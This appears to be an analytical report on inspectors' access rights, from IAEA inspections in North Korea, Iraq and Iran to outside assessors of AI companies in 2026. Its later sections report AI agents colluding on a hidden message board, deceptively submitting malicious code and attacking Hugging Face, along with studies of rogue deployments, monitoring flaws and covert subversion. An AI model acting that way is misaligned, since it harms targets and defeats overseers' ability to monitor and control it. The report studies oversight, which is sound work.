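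Admitting investigators under escort can do more damage than refusing them entry. In November 2014 the Darfur mission sent a team to investigate reports that soldiers had raped about 200 women and girls in the town of Tabit. Sudan turned the team away, then let it in several days later with soldiers and police present. The team announced that it had found no evidence. Human Rights Watch later documented 221 rapes after interviewing witnesses by telephone.

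The incomplete-contract argument also does not explain Tabit well. Sudan had promised free movement, so turning the patrol away breached the agreement and had little to do with gaps in it. The argument works better for flight clearances and customs, where a government can claim to be applying a reasonable procedure. More detailed drafting, such as ABACC's two-hour limit on delays, should help there. But detail is useful only if someone can respond to a breach, and the model agreement offers arbitration, which is of little use to a patrol that needs to reach a village the same day.

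A mission that presses too hard may also have to leave. Labuda (2020) points out in *With or Against the State* that missions usually leave when the host withdraws its consent, as they did in Egypt in 1967 and Chad in 2010. The UN seeks a government's permission even when the Security Council has authorised force and permission isn't legally required. Hosts can also withdraw consent gradually by obstructing parts of a mission's work, as Eritrea did with its helicopter ban.

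When monitors report despite being refused access, the host government may ask them to leave, as Mali did. The government refused to let UN investigators into the village of Moura, where Malian troops and foreign fighters had killed civilians in March 2022. The investigators used interviews and satellite images instead, and in May 2023 the UN human rights office reported that at least 500 people had been killed. Mali called the use of satellites espionage. The next month it asked the UN mission to leave, and even the mission's strongest supporters on the Security Council had to accept.

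### North Korea: a special inspection refused

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium at least three times over several years. American satellite images also showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to store waste from the separation. Waste from the undeclared batches could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had.

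On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked for a *special inspection* of the two sites. Special inspections were the strongest access right in the safeguards agreement because they could include places the state had not declared. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. It also objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence.

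The formal steps went quickly. The board backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice. The board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April by 28 votes to two, with China and Libya against. On 11 May the council, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

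North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and the dispute became a negotiation with the United States. Under a deal in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. It did not have to account for the plutonium it had already produced until much of the construction was complete. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze, but they never inspected the two sites. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

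The refused inspection was still useful. It exposed a false declaration while North Korea had, at most, enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The freeze that followed stopped it from producing more at Yongbyon for eight years, but the right to a special inspection had become something to bargain over.

### Iraq: inspections backed by force

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq accept inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the IAEA looked for nuclear weapons. The council demanded that inspectors have immediate and unrestricted access to any place they chose. In contract terms, it tried to take the residual rights away from the host. It also kept sanctions on Iraq's oil exports until the work was complete.

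UNSCOM's inspectors had their own helicopters and transport aircraft, and the United States lent them a U-2 spy plane. This made it harder for Iraq to obstruct them by controlling their transport. Iraq tried anyway in January 1993, when it refused to let UNSCOM fly its own planes into the country. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraqi targets, and Iraq gave way within days.

UNSCOM, the UN commission overseeing Iraq's disarmament, sometimes had to wait weeks to enter a site. In July 1992 its inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry in Baghdad for 17 days, and a team admitted later found nothing. But UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1995 its questioning forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons.

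The Security Council's unity weakened before the inspections stopped. In October 1997 France, Russia, China and two other members abstained on a resolution that threatened Iraq with a travel ban. Iraq ordered the American inspectors out within a week. It was also refusing access to what it called presidential sites.

Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, negotiated terms for these sites in Baghdad in February 1998. Iraq repeated its promise of unrestricted access, but senior diplomats appointed by Annan had to accompany the inspectors at eight named compounds, which together contained more than 1,000 buildings. On the first visits, about a month later, the inspectors found many of the buildings almost empty. The terms had secured entry and some respect for Iraq's dignity, but the inspectors had lost the advantage of surprise.

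Iraq stopped cooperating again later that year. Inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing to punish the refusal. The bombing also ended the inspections, which did not resume for almost four years. Within weeks, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which lent some support to Iraq's long-standing complaint about spies.

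In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously for a new round of inspections in Iraq. The resolution cancelled the special terms for the presidential sites and gave inspectors the right to interview people in private. American and British forces were gathering near Iraq, and in early December inspectors entered a presidential palace within minutes of arriving. A new UN commission carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it withdrew in March 2003. Blix, who now led it, reported that access had generally been prompt. Private interviews were harder to get, because many scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder.

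Iraq is the clearest case of force securing access for inspectors, but the governments that supplied the force were not bound by the inspectors' findings. The inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own later search found only some old chemical munitions.

### The chemical inspection nobody has asked for

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, appears to grant the strongest access right of all. Any member state can request a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse.

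A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 members of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. A host would therefore need 31 votes to block an inspection, whereas at the Security Council it needs only one permanent member to use its veto.

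The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and record the vehicles that leave. It can then negotiate over how much they may see inside until as late as 108 hours after their arrival. Under this managed access, the host can cover equipment or turn off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

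No state is known to have asked for a challenge inspection. In October 2021, 45 states used a milder provision to send Russia written questions about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

A government that requests an inspection takes a considerable risk. Suppose it is 80% sure that a site holds banned weapons, and inspectors would find them half the time if they were there. Inspectors would still find nothing 60% of the time. The government would then have revealed some of its intelligence, and the host could present the result as proof of innocence. The host might also ask for an inspection in return.

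The threat of inspection may deter cheating even if nobody carries it out, as supporters of the treaty can argue. But the absence of inspections cannot show this, since the record would look the same if hosts did not believe that anyone would ask for one. Going so long without an inspection probably also makes the first request harder, because it would now look like an extraordinary accusation.

### Iran: from missing recordings to missing uranium

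Inspectors have *continuity of knowledge* when an unbroken series of measurements, seals and recordings connects their last full check with the present. A gap is hard to repair because inspectors have to work out what happened while nobody was watching.

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA's cameras continued to run in workshops that made centrifuge parts, but Iran kept the recordings and the agency had no right to see them. Iran promised to release them if the deal was revived, but the deal was never revived.

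Pressure from the board had mixed results. In September 2021 Western governments dropped a planned rebuke after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. In June 2022 the board passed a rebuke, and Iran removed 27 cameras. The agency could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making. In 2023 Iran also barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, which its safeguards agreement allowed.

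Inspectors still visited Iranian facilities almost every day until June 2025. On 13 June, the day after the board's finding of non-compliance, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency.

In September 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, signed an agreement with Iran in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In November he told the agency's board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed a resolution demanding details of Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

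Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, describes what has happened since. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to go in, and Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under the agency's supervision, as part of a final deal. Three weeks later President Trump declared it over.

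By November, inspectors in Iran were working only at the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. They should normally check highly enriched uranium every month. Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier and did not know where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

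Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the agency about in June 2025. Their first visit was due on the day the bombing began. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is. According to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, satellites have shown no sign that Iran is rebuilding the bombed facilities, but Grossi told the Security Council that nothing replaces access.

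Iran's reasons for refusing have some substance. Its ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", and Iran argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. It also fears leaks, especially since the US State Department offered $20 million for information about its nuclear work. Grossi replied that no state can suspend its legal obligations on its own. But he acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, and suggested that inspectors return gradually.

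The threat of attack also makes Iran's refusal harder to interpret. A country that expects air strikes has good reason to hide the location of its uranium even if it is not building a bomb. In the earlier example, if 80% of compliant hosts would refuse under such a threat, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 20% to only 22%, instead of 43%. Grossi reports that the agency cannot rule out diversion, but he does not claim that it took place.

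### Australia: prison doors that the signatory did not control

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture consists of 25 independent experts elected by member states. Under the treaty that created it, its members can visit any place of detention they choose and talk to prisoners in private. A government can object to a particular visit only for urgent reasons, such as serious disorder, and only temporarily.

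Australia joined in 2017, and the subcommittee arrived in October 2022. The federal government cooperated, but the states of New South Wales and Queensland run their own prisons and hospitals. New South Wales refused to let the subcommittee into any of its detention facilities, and Queensland kept it out of inpatient mental health units. The subcommittee suspended the visit on 23 October. It cancelled the rest of it in February 2023 because it still had no assurance of access.

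This was only the second visit the subcommittee had ended in this way, after one to Rwanda. The sanctions for refusing access are mild, and no court can order the prison to admit the subcommittee. The subcommittee normally works in confidence, but if a state does not cooperate, the UN's Committee against Torture can vote to make a public statement or publish the subcommittee's report.

Publicity seems to have had some effect. In 2023 Queensland passed a law to remove legal obstacles to the subcommittee's visits. Australia had little at stake except its reputation, but it evidently cared about that. The dispute was also unusual because one level of government had promised access and officials at another refused it. The experts might have got in if the treaty had required Australia to change its state laws before the first visit.

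### Do such rights matter if nobody can enforce them?

A sceptic can point out that access rights tend to fail when a host has most to hide. North Korea built nuclear weapons, and Iran's uranium is still unaccounted for. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called Iran's referral to the UN Security Council "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably block any action (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

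However, disputes are not typical of how these rights work. In 2025 IAEA inspectors worked at more than 1,400 locations, and the agency drew conclusions about 179 states. Many of those states had nothing to hide and would have let inspectors in anyway, so the figures do not show that the rights caused the access, but they do suggest that refusal is rare enough to attract attention.

A written right of access makes a refusal visible because the host government can no longer say that inspectors had no right to be there. North Korea and Iran had to explain their refusals to the IAEA's board, which could vote on their explanations. A written right works best if the oversight body publishes the refusals it meets, which peacekeeping missions do unevenly. The Stimson Center recommends that the secretary-general's reports describe each violation of a status-of-forces agreement and the efforts to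 resolve it.

A state that is seen to deny inspectors access faces consequences only if other governments impose them. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to cooperate and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. Nine years later, Iran accepted much wider inspections in exchange for relief from those sanctions. When the board referred Iran again in 2026, the Council's permanent members disagreed, and the referral led to a debate. Regulators that can fine a host under their own law, as the EU can with AI companies, do not need to assemble a coalition of governments.

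The host must also be able to avoid the penalty by granting access. Iraq could do so in January 1993, when the bombing stopped after it let the planes in. By March 2003, letting inspectors in was no longer enough to prevent an invasion. Air strikes on Iran began the day after a formal finding, and a memorandum collapsed within three weeks, so Iran has little reason to expect that access would bring safety. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA's board meeting on 19 November 2026. Iran's president has said that the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

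## How much access do outside assessors of AI companies have?

Before AI companies admitted outside assessors, Microsoft and OpenAI tried reviewing each other's releases. In 2021 they set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and built OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a new model to the public. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go to the board before its first release. The board's review included finding out what the model could do. By 2023 the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

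Microsoft had reportedly bypassed the board once already. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relayed an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing on people in India in 2022 without telling them. Microsoft ran the test without clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to the investigation. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* had reported in early 2023 that public testing of the chatbot began there in November 2022 and that it was already misbehaving. When a former OpenAI employee described the test publicly in 2024, Microsoft first denied using an OpenAI model, then acknowledged small tests of an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed.

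OpenAI had built the model, so its board members could examine it whenever they liked, and the company reportedly knew about the test. The failure was therefore not one of access in the usual sense. But Microsoft owned the search engine, which made it a host as well as a member of the board. The board's power to approve releases evidently did not enable it to stop one.

The joint board's later history is unclear. Windows Central relayed a report that the India test may have contributed to Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, though OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Neither company seems to have announced that the joint board had closed. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that three former OpenAI employees wrote in October 2026 to the company's directors, its Safety and Security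 Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. All of these belong to OpenAI alone, which suggests that the joint board no longer had much of a role.

### Four arrangements in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and three of its competitors let outsiders examine their internal models, on different terms each time. METR took part in all four arrangements in the table, and OpenAI was a host in each.

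| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face inquiry | Monitoring pilot | November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Assessors | METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | One each from METR and Redwood | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Premises | None reported, apart from a separate exercise at Anthropic | Six days on site | Escorted visits, with company devices | Apollo and Goodfire place staff inside the company |
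| Time | 16 February–16 March | Three visits, 29 July–16 August | 21 July–11 August | Four months for Apollo |
| Data | Best internal models with raw reasoning, plus non-public information | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, but not the main model | Internal code and documentation | Selected models and records, which differ by assessor |
| Interviews | Written questionnaire | Staff answered questions | Some technical staff | Pre-approved staff for Apollo and Transluce |
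| Choice of scope | METR designed the exercise | OpenAI set the dates, and there were seven questions | One monitoring system | A separate topic for each assessor |
| Redaction | Companies could remove non-public facts but not veto the report | OpenAI could remove almost any non-public fact | OpenAI could redact, and assessors could not disclose the redactions | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

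### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

In February and March, METR examined whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the raw *chain of thought*, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also gave METR information about how they used and monitored their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

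The companies had no right to approve the report, so METR was free to reach its own conclusions. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But the companies had already decided which non-public facts about them METR could use, so they controlled how much of the evidence readers could see.

A company could also leave the exercise without any announcement until it had approved those facts. Suppose ten companies join an assessment on these terms, two get damaging results, and both leave. The published report would describe eight companies with no serious problems, and readers would not know that two had left. Milgrom's argument that silence reveals bad news fails here, because readers cannot tell a company that left early from one that never joined.

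METR disclosed its own compromises. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. METR said that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions.

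METR's next work with OpenAI had worse publication terms than the spring exercise. In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed in its opening lines. METR's technical access was broadly similar to what it had in the spring. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without some of the usual restraints, and the raw chain of thought.

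### Six days inside OpenAI

On 28 July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR published what it thought a thorough investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder's summary, METR said investigators should find out which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents colluded or deceived people. They should also ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had taught them to behave this way, and whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR thought such an investigation could take weeks or months.

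*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the narrow task of three researchers who spent two days at OpenAI. They had seven questions to answer. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the researchers read came from the last week of that period. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

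The limits on dates and subjects mattered because the attack was not an isolated incident. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the 80 incidents may differ greatly in size. The three researchers could not have confirmed or refuted it, because they had agreed to examine only one incident.

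OpenAI provided the data in stages. After the first visit, the researchers sent OpenAI a report with questions about how it had put the datasets together. They returned on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In a second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and on 15 and 16 August OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts. The researchers published ten days later.

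The extra time let the researchers correct a small mistake. The term "PHASEONE" appeared often in the agents' messages, and the researchers took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for the agent that coordinated hundreds of others. If they had left after the original two days, they might have misunderstood who was organising the work. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice, but the researchers had no right to insist on a third visit if OpenAI had thought two were enough.

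The investigators also lacked access to the model most involved in the attack, which OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could not rerun the model under different conditions to test whether it would go further, although they could read what the agents had done.

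The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One analysis agent reported that another agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous label, but it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no specific evidence that it had played down the deception on purpose. Still, outside assessors would preferably not rely on the company they are assessing for their tools, and OpenAI supplied the analysis model as well as the transcripts. It also gave the team free use of its models, which the researchers estimated was worth about $400,000.

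OpenAI had agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They state on the cover that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

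The researchers wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders into the next investigation, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

The inquiry still found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. Readers can give these findings close to full weight because they are damaging to OpenAI, which had every reason to prefer smaller numbers. Readers should be more careful about concluding that something did not happen because the report omits it, since it may have happened outside the permitted dates or in transcripts the team never received.

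### Three weeks with the code

During that inquiry, another researcher from METR and another from Redwood worked at OpenAI under quite different terms. From 21 July to 11 August, they tested the company's system for monitoring its own agents. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued computers that never left the building.

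OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency next time.

OpenAI had good reason to keep much of the report private, because a detailed account of a monitoring system's weak points would help an attacker or an agent trying to avoid detection. It is less clear why the assessors could not say that material had been redacted. Ordinary readers would know the summary was incomplete if it included a note that two paragraphs were missing for security reasons, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from it.

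METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the problems affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not checked those fixes. When the summary came out, it described a three-month-old version of the system, and readers had only OpenAI's account of the current one.

Across these three arrangements, the assessors who saw the most had the least freedom to publish. METR saw the spring companies' models from the outside and could publish without approval, while the pilot's assessors read OpenAI's code and could publish only a summary. A host takes a bigger risk when it shows an outsider more, so it will tend to ask for tighter control over what the outsider publishes.

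### The September pledges and Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI industry to slow down and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access". This would be much more access than six days on site, since employees can browse internal systems, ask colleagues questions informally and return each day.

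The negotiations over details were difficult. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Later that week, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that gave up most of this control. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Press coverage may have contributed to this change, but one anonymous source is weak evidence of its cause.

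Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company laptops and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News reported in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that the company is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

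The excluded categories include customer data and legally privileged documents. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that they cover only certain details of model architecture, or design. The architecture exclusion could be important because outsiders rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to understand what it is doing, and whether a model reasons in readable text depends partly on its design. If Anthropic changed the design in a way that made the reasoning less readable, METR would probably notice but might not be free to explain why.

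METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- At the top, they have access similar to an employee's, with about the same publication rights as the middle tier.

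SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face. A claim that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic could therefore refer to a team with or without a veto over the company, so readers need to know which tier did the work.

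METR's list of publications includes two reviews of other chapters in the same risk report since Anthropic announced the arrangement, dated 20 October and 5 November. The first came only five days after the announcement, so METR may have done much of the work under older terms. It is too soon to judge what six people with employee-level access can find.

Some security specialists doubt that a six-person METR team is enough. Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, said that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He thinks the METR team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that some will go unread. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another firm, called the arrangement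 "the best news I've seen all week", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

Krell's objection is about capacity, so hiring more staff would resolve it. A bigger weakness in the comparison with banks is that banks cannot choose their supervisors, while Anthropic chose METR and OpenAI chose its own assessors. Experts told Reuters that letting companies choose their evaluators makes the evaluators less independent.

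### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors when it dismissed three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, and CBS News published *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) on 1 October. At least two of the researchers had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

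Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three published a letter on 8 October saying that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term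 corporate interests.

OpenAI disputed the researchers' account. It said a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they described in their letter. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter on the need to keep models monitorable and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes an earlier statement, taken from The Wall Street Journal, about information mishandled outside established company procedures.

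Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI keeps personnel matters private and has not said what the researchers shared or with whom. The researchers may have broken a rule that most companies would enforce, been unusually troublesome employees, or both.

The consequences for the assessors are similar either way. Investigators depend on staff who know where the relevant records are and which official explanations to doubt. An OpenAI engineer who read about the dismissals knew that the company had fired METR's main contact, but not what the contact had done wrong. A cautious engineer would say as little as possible to assessors. The monitors in Ukraine could at least record each time medical staff declined to talk, but assessors have nothing to record if an engineer never comes to them.

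The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR. But six weeks later, OpenAI signed with four organisations, including METR.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

The four organisations have different tasks, and OpenAI offered them very different terms. Apollo Research has the best-documented agreement. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these claims from the company's announcement. "Subversion" here means a model covertly working against its developer.

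- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

All four claims are that something is absent or would be noticed, and a host cannot prove this with examples it chose itself. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes during training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. This should help a good deal in testing the claim about training. To test the claim about internal use, Apollo will also need a sample of activity that the monitors did not flag, because a successful attempt at subversion is most likely to be there.

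OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are better for readers than those of the summer pilot, which did not let assessors independently disclose redactions.

The terms for interviews are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo cannot publish what they say unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a *company attestation*, a formal statement that something is true. Assessors can cite an attestation, but they have not established the fact themselves. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a training run. If Apollo finds the warning in the records, it can publish. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines,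 Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

That last provision makes attestations more useful, because a published refusal is weak evidence against OpenAI, and the prospect of one gives the company a reason to confirm true statements that are merely embarrassing. But an attestation is still the company's own claim, and a reader who sees it in an assessor's report might mistake it for a finding. OpenAI also learns from the procedure what the assessors have heard, and possibly from whom, since the list of approved interviewees is short.

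METR has the most freedom to choose what to examine, but within a narrow area. It will look for misaligned behaviour, which developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest run to date of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample from checkpoints and look through the monitoring records. The largest run is a sensible choice because the most capable behaviour probably develops there, but the assessment excludes other runs. METR had proposed a broader assessment. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitoring system.

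Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its models after the main stage of training. It has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, Mother Jones reported.

Goodfire is in a different position from the other three. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it hardly counts as outside oversight.

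### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes of OpenAI's outside assessments were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use at work, according to Boise State Public Radio. This is a serious gap, because interviews with pre-approved employees are a poor substitute for messages that employees wrote to each other months earlier, with no assessor in mind. Those messages are some of the best evidence in the company that management could not have shaped for the assessment.

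Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors and given them worthwhile questions without being forced to. But he noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He read this as a retreat from that stronger pledge and hoped he was wrong.

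OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

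The reply is reasonable for a first phase, and Apollo's four months are a real improvement on six days. But it does not show that OpenAI has kept its promise, because an employee does not need the company's approval before talking to a colleague. A lack of industry standards cannot be the whole explanation, since Anthropic gave METR something much closer to employee access a month earlier.

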